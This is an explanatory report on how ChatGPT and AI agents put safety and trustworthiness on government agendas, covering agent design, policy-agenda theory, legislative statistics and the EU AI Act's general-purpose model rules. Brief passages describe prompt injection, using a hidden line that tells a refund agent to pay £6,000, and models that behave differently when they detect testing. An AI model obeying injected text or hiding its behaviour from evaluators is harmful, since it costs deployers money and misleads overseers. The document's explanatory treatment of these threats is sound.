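# How Generative and Agentic AI Put Safety and Trustworthiness on Government Agendas

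## What generative and agentic AI are, and what governments mean by safe and trustworthy

Generative AI is artificial intelligence that produces new text, images, audio, video or code from patterns learned in training data. It reached a mass public in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Governments have since written rules for the technology, founded institutes to test it and held summits on its dangers. Developers have also turned the same kind of model into AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as generate content. Officials say they want these systems to be safe, secure and trustworthy. The three words have separate histories, and governments will worry about different harms depending on which one they put first.

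A generative model learns its behaviour from examples, whereas a conventional program follows instructions written by a programmer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains the method, called deep learning, for policymakers. Data passes through layers of simple processing units, loosely modelled on the brain's neurons, and each connection between units has a strength called a weight. When the model gets a training example wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the next attempt closer, repeating this over very large collections of text or images. In an image model, the early layers come to detect edges and the later ones faces, though nobody programmed them to do so. A model that has processed enough 19th-century English romantic poetry can write more of it. The method also explains why language models can make false statements, since they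 produce words that are probable but not necessarily true.

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The same language model may summarise a contract, translate a letter and write software. "Generative" refers to a model's output and "general-purpose" to its range of uses, so a program that only turns photographs into cartoons is generative but not general-purpose. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Most businesses that want one therefore buy access to somebody else's. The developer that puts a model or system on the market is its provider, and a shop or ministry that uses the system in its own work is a deployer.

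### From a model to an agent

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools, with little human intervention, to reach a goal. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), written for the French data protection authority, describes how ChatGPT gained the necessary parts one at a time. The November 2022 version was only a language model. OpenAI added web browsing in March 2023, memory in February 2024, and support for the Model Context Protocol in June 2025. The protocol is a common standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting models to outside applications.

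A language model can only produce text, so it uses a tool by writing a request in a format that another program understands, such as an instruction to look up a certain order number. The software around the model carries out the request and returns the result as text for the model to read. Engineers call this function calling, and they call the surrounding software the harness. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the harness as the code that runs the tools and keeps the model taking turns without human intervention.

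Memory lets the agent track its progress through a long task and reuse what it learned in earlier ones. Permissions determine what its tools can access or change. Two agents running on the same model can cause very different harm if one can only read customer records and the other can change them. Specialists call the combination of tools, permissions and reachable systems the agent's action space.

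A loop turns these parts into an agent. Anthropic describes it as a repeated cycle of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting, in which the model decides how to reach the goal instead of following a script as an ordinary program would. A person does not always have to start the loop. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other security agencies, lists the things a designer sets, including triggers, which are conditions under which the agent starts work by itself.

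### One refund, handled twice

The Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) lists refunds among the jobs that British businesses may already be giving to agents. Suppose a customer writes to an online shop to say that a £60 kettle arrived cracked and to ask for a refund.

The shop first handles this with a chatbot. An employee pastes the email into the chatbot and asks for a polite reply. The draft may be wrong, and may even promise something the shop's policy forbids, but no money has moved yet. The employee looks up the order, sees that the kettle arrived eleven days ago, decides the claim is valid, corrects the draft, sends it and makes the payment.

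A year later, the shop has an agent that starts work when the email arrives. The model plans its steps, queries the order database, and checks the customer's account, where it finds one earlier refund. It then fetches the refund policy, determines that the claim qualifies, and calls the payment tool. If the tool returns an error, the model uses the error message to try another option, such as store credit. After receiving confirmation, the agent emails the customer and files a note for next time, and the employee learns about the case only from a log, if at all.

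| Step | With the chatbot | With the agent | Where the human has dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | The employee opens the email and writes a prompt | The email triggers the agent | Nobody chooses to use AI on this case |
| Finding the facts | The employee opens the account | The agent queries the database | Nobody at the shop sees the evidence |
| Deciding | The employee applies the policy | The model applies the policy | Nobody judges the claim |
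| Paying | The employee makes the payment | The agent calls the payment tool | Nobody can refuse at the last moment |
| Replying and checking | The employee corrects and sends the draft | The agent sends its own text and reads the confirmation | Nobody is placed to notice a mistake |

The difference matters when the system makes payments. An employee can fix a bad draft in a minute, but a bad payment has left the account before anyone sees it. Staff still do some of the work, but beforehand, when they write the policy, grant the permissions and set the limits. In *Governing with agentic AI*, an OECD working group of government officials describes the change in the same way, with a person setting the goal and the boundaries instead of directing each step.

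The shop could have given its agent less autonomy. Most AI agents are not fully autonomous, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. They grade agents by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The employee with the chatbot is roughly an operator, and the employee with the log an observer. The shop could keep a human veto by making the employee an approver. The agent would do everything up to the payment and then wait for a click, perhaps only for sums above £100. But Bengio and colleagues warn of automation bias, the habit of trusting a system's output without enough scrutiny, and an employee who approves several hundred refunds a day could easily develop it.

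### A term without a settled definition

Computer scientists talked about agents long before ChatGPT. Darous traces the idea to Shakey, a 1960s robot, and counts robotic vacuum cleaners among the older agents. The term now centres on language models but has no agreed definition. Darous finds around ten proposed definitions in the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a February 2026 survey of the terminology.

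Official descriptions of AI agents can differ widely. In the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent must be able to take in input from its environment and, based on that input, carry out actions that may affect the environment. In the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an agent also has a degree of autonomy and specific goals, uses tools as needed and adapts to changing circumstances.

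A chatbot that searches the web before it answers is hard to classify. The Commission gives function calls as an example of an action, so the chatbot would seem to count as an agent. It would probably not count under a stricter test that Darous quotes from the French research institute Inria, which requires autonomy in action rather than mere access to information. The refund agent meets all of these definitions.

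"Agentic AI" is the general name for AI agents and for systems made of several of them, though usage of this term also varies. The OECD reserves it for groups of co-ordinated agents that divide up a task and work on it over a long period. For example, one agent might read the refund claim, a second check it for fraud and a third pay the refund. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also apply the term to a single agent. Statistics on the spread of agentic AI may therefore cover different kinds of system. EU law defines neither "AI agent" nor "agentic AI", and the Commission applies the AI Act's existing categories to agents.

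### Trustworthy AI

Governments had terms for judging AI before any of these products existed. "Trustworthy AI" is the policy ideal of AI that is lawful, fair, transparent, robust and accountable. Two documents from the spring of 2019 shaped this ideal.

The first came from an expert group that advised the EU. In the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the group asked that AI be lawful, ethical and robust, and turned this into seven requirements:

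- oversight by people, who must stay able to make informed decisions
- safety and resilience, with a fallback for when the system fails
- protection of personal data and control over who may use it
- openness about how the system reaches its decisions, and about the fact that it is a machine
- fair treatment of every group, and access for disabled people
- benefit to society and the natural world, with future generations counted in
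- responsibility for the results, including a way for people to obtain redress.

The experts named three forms of human oversight that policymakers still use. A human in the loop can intervene in each decision, a human on the loop watches the system run and can step in, and a human in command decides whether and when to use the system at all. At the shop, the employee who approves payments is in the loop, a colleague who monitors the log is on the loop, and the manager who let an agent handle refunds is in command. In 2020 the group added a checklist that developers and deployers could use to assess themselves.

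On 22 May 2019, six weeks after the EU guidelines, ministers of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Its five principles are inclusive growth and well-being; respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The Recommendation is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment. According to *Evolving with innovation*, the OECD's account of the 2024 revision, 47 jurisdictions had done so.

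Generative AI led the OECD to revise its Recommendation on AI. In November 2023 the OECD changed its definition of an AI system to include "content" among the possible outputs. In May 2024 ministers added references to misinformation, misuse and uses outside a system's intended purpose. They also added that people should be able to override, repair or safely take out of service a system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. This clause seems written with agents in mind, although the OECD's explanation does not mention them. For the refund agent, it means having a working off switch and someone who knows how to use it.

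### AI safety

AI safety is the prevention of serious harm from AI, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Its advocates focus first on the most capable models and the worst harm they might cause or help someone cause. Governments adopted this language at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where they declared that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". Bengio and colleagues, whose report grew out of that summit, examine biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, meaning AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. They also cover less extreme subjects, such as unreliable output and jobs.

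The first edition, in 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition drops all four, though some are central to trustworthy AI, and leaves such broader concerns to other assessments, including that of a United Nations panel. A fairness specialist examining the refund agent would ask whether it rejects more claims from some neighbourhoods than from others, and whether refused customers can find out why. A safety specialist would also examine the underlying model, and ask whether it could help an amateur make a pathogen, or whether it behaves differently when it can detect that it is being tested.

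The two camps also differ over how much evidence to wait for. In its account of the 2024 revision, the OECD said that its principles address "tangible" risks rather than hypothetical scenarios, which it monitors by other means. Bengio and colleagues chose the least understood risks, because a government that waits for conclusive data may leave its population exposed. They concede that acting early can entrench measures that do not work. The line between tangible and hypothetical risks has since shifted. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, report that several developers' own tests no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. They also cite Anthropic's disclosure that someone misused its model for a largely automated set of cyberattacks in 2025.

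The safety and trustworthiness camps overlap, and they disagree mostly over what gets staff, money and testing time. Safety is one of the EU group's seven requirements and part of one OECD principle, so on paper trustworthiness includes it. Casper and Mindermann reverse the relation, describing safety research as work to make AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful. The camps also share some people. According to CSER, a Cambridge University centre for the study of existential risk, its co-founder Jaan Tallinn was one of the 52 experts who wrote the EU guidelines, and he is also listed among the contributors in Singapore seven years later. At Bletchley, the governments also acknowledged human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy.

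### Security, the third label

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), the technology secretary, told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* that the institute's remit was serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Other parts of the department would handle freedom of speech and decisions about what counts as bias. Kyle presented this as the institute's focus all along. Critics saw a retreat. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, was among those who objected in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

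Kyle's text supports the claim of continuity, at least on severe harm, because it still includes possible danger from the models themselves as well as from criminals who misuse them. But the new name made it clearer that officials who wanted software examined for discrimination would need to go elsewhere.

The United States also dropped "safety" from its institute's name, but did not replace it with "security". In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The center still works on national security. A taskforce that tests models for national security risks, founded under the institute's old name, was still growing in May 2026, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government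 Taskforce*, a page from NIST, the federal standards agency.

"Security" also has an older meaning, protecting the system itself from attackers, which may be more useful for agents than Kyle's aim of protecting the country from people armed with AI. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use this older meaning, and advise organisations to treat AI security as ordinary cyber security because AI runs on software, hardware and networks like any other IT. Their concern includes prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads so that the system follows them. If the email about the cracked kettle contained a hidden line telling the agent to refund £6,000, and the agent obeyed, the shop would have a security failure, even if the agent treated everyone else fairly and its model contained little information about pathogens.

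## How far ChatGPT put AI risk on government agendas

Governments already knew that AI could do harm when ChatGPT appeared. The EU and the OECD had both described trustworthy AI by the spring of 2019, more than three years earlier. But ChatGPT may have changed how much time governments spent on the subject. Political scientists define an agenda as the short list of matters that officials and legislators are seriously working on at any moment, and they have a well-known theory of how a new subject gets onto it.

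### Problems, solutions and politics

The multiple streams framework, which the political scientist John Kingdon published in 1984, treats policymaking as three mostly separate streams of activity. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) explains the framework and applies it to AI.

The problem stream is the argument over which conditions need action. Biased hiring software may exist for years before anyone in government treats it as a problem. That can change after a disaster (a "focusing event" in the theory), a worrying statistic (an "indicator") or bad results from an existing programme. In the policy stream, civil servants, academics and consultants work on proposals, often with no particular crisis in mind. Most of their ideas are dropped. Those that survive tend to be technically workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who would have to adopt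 them. The political stream consists of the national mood, pressure from interest groups and who is in office.

Suppose engineers have wanted yearly bridge inspections for a decade and have a costed plan. Then a bridge collapses, newspapers count the other bridges of the same age, and a minister facing an election adopts the plan. In Kingdon's terms, a policy window has opened, and the engineers, as "policy entrepreneurs", have used it to join the streams. Without the plan, or with a minister who had just promised to cut inspections, the collapse might have led only to a week of headlines.

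The launch of ChatGPT fits only a loose definition of a focusing event. Schiff notes that Birkland and Warnement, who specialize in the subject, reserve the term for events that are sudden, fairly uncommon, typically harmful and confined to a particular place. The launch was sudden, but it hurt nobody and reached most of the world at once. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, still call it a focusing event, and it does fit the looser meaning of a sudden and visible event that makes policymakers attend to a problem. The problem with a collapsed bridge is obvious, but a chatbot that writes fluent essays might be a sign of coming fraud, unemployment, economic growth or human extinction, so somebody had to persuade governments which of these to expect.

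### What moved Washington before ChatGPT

Schiff's study gives a baseline for the United States. The federal government had collected its key AI strategy documents on one website, and Schiff read the 63 relevant ones from 2016 to 2020. They ran to about 2,300 pages, and Schiff labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions, events and indicators they mentioned. Events and indicators counted as "traditional" if they concerned the economy, technical progress or foreign rivals, and as "transformative" if they concerned scandals, disasters, protests, poverty or unfair treatment.

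Nearly 96% of the focusing events and 84% of the indicators were traditional. Forty documents mentioned at least one traditional event, and only ten mentioned a transformative one. By then the press had reported wrongful arrests, sexist hiring algorithms and crashes of self-driving cars, but federal officials rarely cited them. Although 57 of the 63 documents discussed ethics, officials usually cited growth or China as reasons for acting.

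Schiff attributes this partly to the policy stream. Privacy had technical fixes that an agency could fund, while inequality had none, and remedies for it would have met political resistance. Agencies also tended to pursue broad ethical aims through tools they already used, such as research grants and training.

The study is a limited guide to the years that followed, for two reasons. First, Schiff counted expert warnings as traditional, so a document that quoted Stephen Hawking on the dangers of AI would have gone into the same group as one about trade. Such warnings hardly appeared in the documents, but they were central in 2023. Second, the documents come mainly from the executive branch, and Congress framed AI differently. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared 4.9 million public Twitter messages about AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 from members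 of Congress. Ethics featured in 413 of the congressional messages and innovation in 417. When the public tweeted more about AI in general or its economic side, members of Congress later did so too, but public worry about ethics did not have the same effect.

If that pattern lasted until 2022, ChatGPT could well have influenced Congress by suddenly getting many people to talk about AI, whatever they were saying about it.

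### November 2022 to November 2023

Policymakers already had proposals for regulating AI when ChatGPT arrived. The European Commission, for example, had proposed its AI Act in 2021. *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (Cheung, 2024) describes generative AI as feeding debates about regulation that were already under way. Agreeing on the problem was harder, and two open statements in the spring of 2023 were attempts to define it.

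In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published a letter signed by AI researchers and company chiefs that asked developers to pause work on the largest language models for six months. Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for work on bias in AI, and several co-authors replied through the DAIR Institute that the letter drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) describes the dispute as one between long-term risks, such as extinction, and short-term ones, such as job losses, disinformation and discrimination. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, published by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

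The March letter also called for dedicated AI regulators, audits of powerful systems and legal liability for harm caused by AI. No government imposed the pause, and the May statement proposed no specific measures. But together the two texts put fear of extinction, until then a minority concern, before politicians under the names of well-known scientists and the companies building the technology.

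Other measures followed within months. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. At the time, European legislators were adding rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act, China had put an AI law on its legislative agenda, and Britain was about to host the Bletchley summit.

Britain provides the best evidence that fear changed policy. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that the government changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis and talk of a threat to humanity. A post on the media-law blog Inforrm similarly observed that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, quickly shifted position after seeming friendly to the technology industry.

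In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) describe the alarm of 2023 and 2024 as a technopanic, their term for an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology, and object to its "extreme rhetoric". They disagree with the people who signed the statements about whether the fear was justified. Kingdon's theory cannot settle that disagreement, because a policy window can open for an exaggerated problem as easily as for a real one.

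### The size of the surge

News coverage of AI grew almost immediately after ChatGPT's launch. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering the six months on either side of the launch. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, more than sixfold. They report a tenfold rise in their summary, which the averages do not support. They also found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, but the increase is large even with a generous allowance for that.

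*When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analysed speeches from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly, using language-processing software and close reading. Discussion of AI surged in all four legislatures after ChatGPT's release, and concerns about ethics and regulation accounted for most of the growth.

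The sharpest jump was in the number of people called to testify about AI before the US Congress. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives 5 witnesses in 2017, 18 in 2022 and 131 in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. The figure for 2025 was 102, below the peak but still more than five times the 2022 figure.

Worldwide, the growth looks steadier. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) counts mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries and finds 1,557 in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024, a rise of 21.3%. The 2024 total was more than nine times that of 2016. These figures show that the interest lasted, but measuring ChatGPT's own effect would require a comparison with 2022. The 2024 total also averages only about 25 mentions per country for the whole year, too few for AI to have displaced subjects such as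 pensions or health care.

Officials' opinions also shifted. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) put the same questions to elected members of county, town and city governments before and after ChatGPT's launch, with 524 respondents in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, halving the gap between the parties. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative grew from 35% to 55%. If the two groups were comparable random samples, chance would rarely produce a difference above about six points, so the shift is almost certainly real.

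New laws came more slowly than attention. Hatz and colleagues report that the number of AI bills proposed in Congress roughly doubled, from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, but disagreement there made comprehensive legislation unlikely. Federal agencies acted later. Stanford HAI counts 25 AI-related regulations in 2023 and 59 in 2024. For new state laws in 2023, Hatz and colleagues give 14 and Stanford HAI gives 49, evidently because they define AI laws differently.

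### Was ChatGPT the cause?

All of these comparisons place the break at about the time of ChatGPT's release. The number of congressional witnesses grew from 5 to 18 over five years, then rose sevenfold in a single year, which a steady trend would not produce. A new Congress took office in January 2023, with a different party in control of the House, and new committee chairs might have called more AI hearings anyway. But they cannot explain the surge that Suter and colleagues found in Bern and Singapore, so whatever happened at the end of 2022 affected several countries at about the same time.

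Showing that ChatGPT alone was the cause is harder. Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences between their surveys, and they list several releases from the same period, including the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Google's Bard and OpenAI's more capable GPT-4. Ryazanov and colleagues also make no formal claim about cause. Yearly counts cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT's launch on 30 November from that of GPT-4's release the following March.

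OpenAI was already developing GPT-4 when it released ChatGPT, so GPT-4 is a rival explanation for governments' attention to AI risk. The open statements came from people who had worried about AI for years, but they found a large audience in 2023 at least partly because the public had just encountered a chatbot that could hold a conversation. If the statements influenced governments, ChatGPT was therefore partly responsible, and the same is true of much of the news coverage.

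Governments would probably have paid more attention to AI in 2023 even without ChatGPT. Studies that Ryazanov and colleagues review date the growth in press coverage of AI to about 2014 to 2016, and image generators were attracting interest by the summer of 2022. ChatGPT's launch reached every comparable country, so researchers cannot observe what would have happened without it. ChatGPT probably brought forward and greatly enlarged a rise in attention that had already begun, but how much it added is unknown.

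### More attention, much the same story

Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer found that the narratives in the European Parliament's documents on AI hardly changed from 2020 to 2024, a period that runs from before ChatGPT to the adoption of the AI Act. According to *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from CAIS, the German research institute where Goldmann works, the Parliament consistently portrayed AI as something people could govern, called for co-ordinated regulation and cast most actors favourably, as heroes or beneficiaries.

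Related work by Goldmann, *Contrasting AI Narratives in Parliaments*, helps to explain why. Researchers manually coded about 1,400 narratives in 18 documents from the European Parliament and 25 from the German Bundestag. In the preliminary results, the most common plot in both parliaments was a "story of control", in which AI causes difficulties that the right policy can manage. Almost any news can fit such a story. Members of the European Parliament who already thought that AI was risky and that European law could control it could treat ChatGPT as another reason to finish the draft law and extend it to general-purpose models, without changing their view of the technology.

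This is compatible with the surge that Suter and colleagues found in the same parliament, because they measured how much members talked about AI and on what themes. It also fits their finding that each legislature approached AI through its existing concerns, since ChatGPT was ambiguous enough to be interpreted in many ways. American legislators stressed defence, Singapore's stressed innovation and the workforce, and the EU's stressed ethical governance. Swiss legislators talked about AI much less, and mostly about regulating it.

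The choice of documents may explain some of the stability. Official parliamentary papers go through drafting and negotiation, which tends to remove sudden changes of tone, and Goldmann's collection includes only 18 European Parliament documents for five years. Speeches by members who had just tried a chatbot would be more likely to show surprise.

After ChatGPT's launch, news outlets published more articles about AI, and a larger share of them used language about danger. Ryazanov and colleagues found such language in 37.7% of articles before the launch and 44.8% afterwards. Applied to the monthly averages, those shares give roughly 50 such articles a month before and 377 after, a more than sevenfold increase. Had the share stayed at 37.7%, the higher volume alone would have produced about 317 a month, so only about a fifth of the increase came from the change in share.

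The researchers also read 400 of the sentences that contained such language, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the launch and about two thirds of those from after it. In the rest, AI was helping against some other danger or its role was unclear. Fraud and other specific abuses accounted for much of the change, but sentences about unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled. In this sample, the framing did shift, in a direction consistent with the spring statements.

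Britain is the clearest case of a government that changed its position as well as its timetable. This may be because Britain had no equivalent to the EU's detailed bill, which was in progress and gave EU politicians a vocabulary and a plan. Two cases are too few to be confident of this explanation.

### Who gets to define the problem

People gain power when their interpretation of an ambiguous event is accepted, and in Sweden those people were often professors. Bruinsma and colleagues collected 74 newspaper opinion pieces about AI, published up to October 2023. Academics wrote 31, people from companies 15 and politicians 14. The politicians never wrote about long-term risk, and most of their pieces raised no risk at all. Most of the warnings about extinction came from academics. These academics were mathematicians, economists and philosophers, and none were computer scientists. Swedish politicians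 may have kept quiet because the law was being made in Brussels, and Bruinsma and colleagues note that the EU had taken the lead. Opinion pieces also show only who argues in public, so they can't be used to tell who meets ministers in private.

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh argue that large technology companies were the main winners. They say Big Tech is active in all three of Kingdon's streams, whereas his theory assumes that different people dominate each one, which makes it difficult for any one interest to control them all. Their poster, *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, describes how the companies gain influence in each stream. The companies affect which problems people notice by hiring leading researchers, funding university work and controlling the platforms through which news travels. They make certain solutions look cheap and practical because they own the infrastructure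 those solutions would run on. They also lobby, finance political actors and exchange staff with government. On this account, ChatGPT strengthened the companies' existing position because governments suddenly needed to understand a technology that a few firms controlled.

*The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2026) goes further and gives the companies a category of their own. Taeihagh told the National University of Singapore that the team had expected more clashes between the companies and governments but instead saw a "symbiosis", as officials came to rely on the companies' tools. Taeihagh also concedes that states are not passive and that a public backlash can still stop the companies. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is harsher, describing industry interference and government complicity.

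Witness lists from congressional hearings on AI allow a partial test of ChatGPT's effect on the agenda. Stanford HAI groups the witnesses by two-year Congress, but its data for the latest Congress cover only 2025.

| Years | Industry | Academia | Government | Other, including civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | 13% | 26% | 35% | 26% |
| 2019–20 | 19% | 35% | 17% | 30% |
| 2021–22 | 28% | 19% | 25% | 28% |
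| 2023–24 | 27% | 25% | 15% | 33% |
| 2025 | 37% | 15% | 10% | 38% |

Industry's share nearly tripled over the whole period, which supports the claim that companies have gained ground. The timing gives less support to the claim about generative AI, because the share had already doubled before ChatGPT and then stayed flat for two years while the shares of academics and civil society rose. It rose again in 2025, under a new Congress and a new administration that wanted less regulation. Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group, although the mixed "other" category is one percentage point larger.

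Shares also don't show how much the number of witnesses grew. Industry supplied 37% of the 102 witnesses in 2025, or about 38 people, which is twice the total number of witnesses in 2022. But access is a weak measure of influence, because a committee may call an executive to attack the company, and the most important conversations may happen outside hearings.

The usual explanation for why Congress asks companies about AI is that they know the answers. Stanford HAI says private firms may be more relevant as technical witnesses because they now release most of the leading models and pay for most of the infrastructure. A senator who wants to know how developers test a model before release has few other people to ask. But Stanford HAI adds that the same position may make firms more active in shaping the rules that apply to them, so their expertise does not rule out concern about their influence.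 The reliance on experts also predates ChatGPT. Schiff found frequent calls for public participation in federal documents from 2016 to 2020, but most of the concrete recommendations named experts from industry or government.

The disagreement is ultimately about whether governments can check what the companies tell them. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* (2025) attributes much of the firms' "narrative power", their ability to set the terms in which others discuss AI, to decades in which governments let their own technical expertise decline. The survey of American local officials is consistent with this: 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt adequately informed. Officials who feel poorly informed may accept a company's account of the risks because they have no other. One remedy was for governments to employ people who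 could examine the models directly, and in November 2023 Britain and the United States set up institutes to do so.

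## The model rules and testing institutes created after ChatGPT

Unlike the testing institutes, much of the law that developers now work under began in drafts older than ChatGPT. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT launched, and built it around the uses of AI. Negotiators then had to add rules for models that serve thousands of uses at once. The White House, the Chinese government and several American states wrote their own measures, which place quite different requirements on developers.

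### Rules for uses and rules for models

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by intended purpose, the use the provider has in mind. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, contrasts software that screens job applicants, which could do serious harm and would face strict duties, with a spam filter, which would not. EU product law treats lifts and medical devices similarly, an approach that works when the maker knows what the product is for.

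A language model has no single purpose. The model behind the shop's refund agent may also rank job applicants for an employer and mark essays for a school. Under a purely use-based law, the firms that sell the recruitment and marking software would have to answer for the model's training data and testing, although they did not train it and can't inspect its training. The company that trained it would have no duties, because it chose neither use. A flaw in the model would appear in every product built on it, and each firm would have to discover it separately. Some dangers also have little to do with any product. For example, a list of regulated products would not cover an amateur who used a model to help make a pathogen.

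Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the 2023 pause letter. The institute lobbied for the EU's model rules, so Uuk's account comes from a participant. According to Uuk, the institute and others warned in a public consultation in August 2021 that the proposal did not address general-purpose AI. Official drafts from the following months show that governments had also noticed the gap.

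### How the AI Act gained its model chapter

Slovenia chaired the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, in the second half of 2021. Its progress report, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2021), explains that the Slovenian presidency added a new title on general-purpose AI because someone might build such technology into another system while the original provider had little or no influence over whether that system complied with the law.

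Slovenia proposed exempting the original provider. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the key passage, under which general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Selling one would therefore trigger no duties by itself, but a firm that built one into a regulated product would become that product's provider and take on the duties. In the same draft, the Council of the EU included "generative AI systems" in the definition of AI, a year before ChatGPT's release.

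France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed the Slovenian approach. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) reports that a 13 May text deleted the exemption. The text applied the law to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes, and gave their providers some of the duties.

The Council adopted its position unanimously on 6 December 2022 (Council of the EU, 2024), six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Governments had been negotiating the text for more than a year, so it was not a response to ChatGPT. But the Council had postponed the difficult part. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2022), the rules for high-risk systems would not apply directly, and the Commission would decide how to adapt them after studying the likely effects.

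The European Parliament did not adopt its position until 14 June 2023, after its members had seen ChatGPT, GPT-4 and that spring's open statements. In a note for the final negotiations, the Council of the EU (2023) compared its own approach with Parliament's. The Council wanted to regulate general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses, while Parliament wanted to regulate "foundation models", the large models underneath such systems, before anyone built them into a product. Parliament also wrote the requirements into the law itself instead of leaving them to the Commission.

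The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI nearly failed in the last month of negotiations. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models should follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Eighteen months earlier, France had pushed to bring general-purpose AI into the law, but it now had a promising developer of its own, Mistral.

Negotiators were still changing the rules for general-purpose models in the final two weeks of talks. On 28 November 2023, the Council presidency proposed to presume that a model had "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^26 operations, and to consider separately whether it had 10,000 business users in the EU. *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a draft of 6 December, removed the user count from the classification rule and lowered the computing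 threshold to 10^25. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that training GPT-4, the best-known model at the time, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so only the lower threshold would have covered it. The later draft also required model evaluation only from providers of the most capable models, rather than from all providers of general-purpose models. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

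The AI Act's draft already included general-purpose AI, so ChatGPT's influence is much easier to see in how the rules changed after December 2022. The Council's text covered systems that might end up in high-risk products and left their duties undecided. A year later, the law had binding duties for the models themselves, an extra tier for systemic risk and a new office to enforce them. Parliament might have added some of this anyway, since it had not finished its position when ChatGPT appeared. But the extra tier rests on a fear of very capable models that was rare in EU drafting before 2023, and Uuk's judgement that ChatGPT made the gap "politically impossible to ignore" seems about right.

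### The 10^25 line

In the Act, systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Regulators can't easily measure a model's capability before it exists, so the Act uses the amount of computation in training as a first indication. The unit is the floating-point operation, one arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk.

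Engineers estimate the total with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

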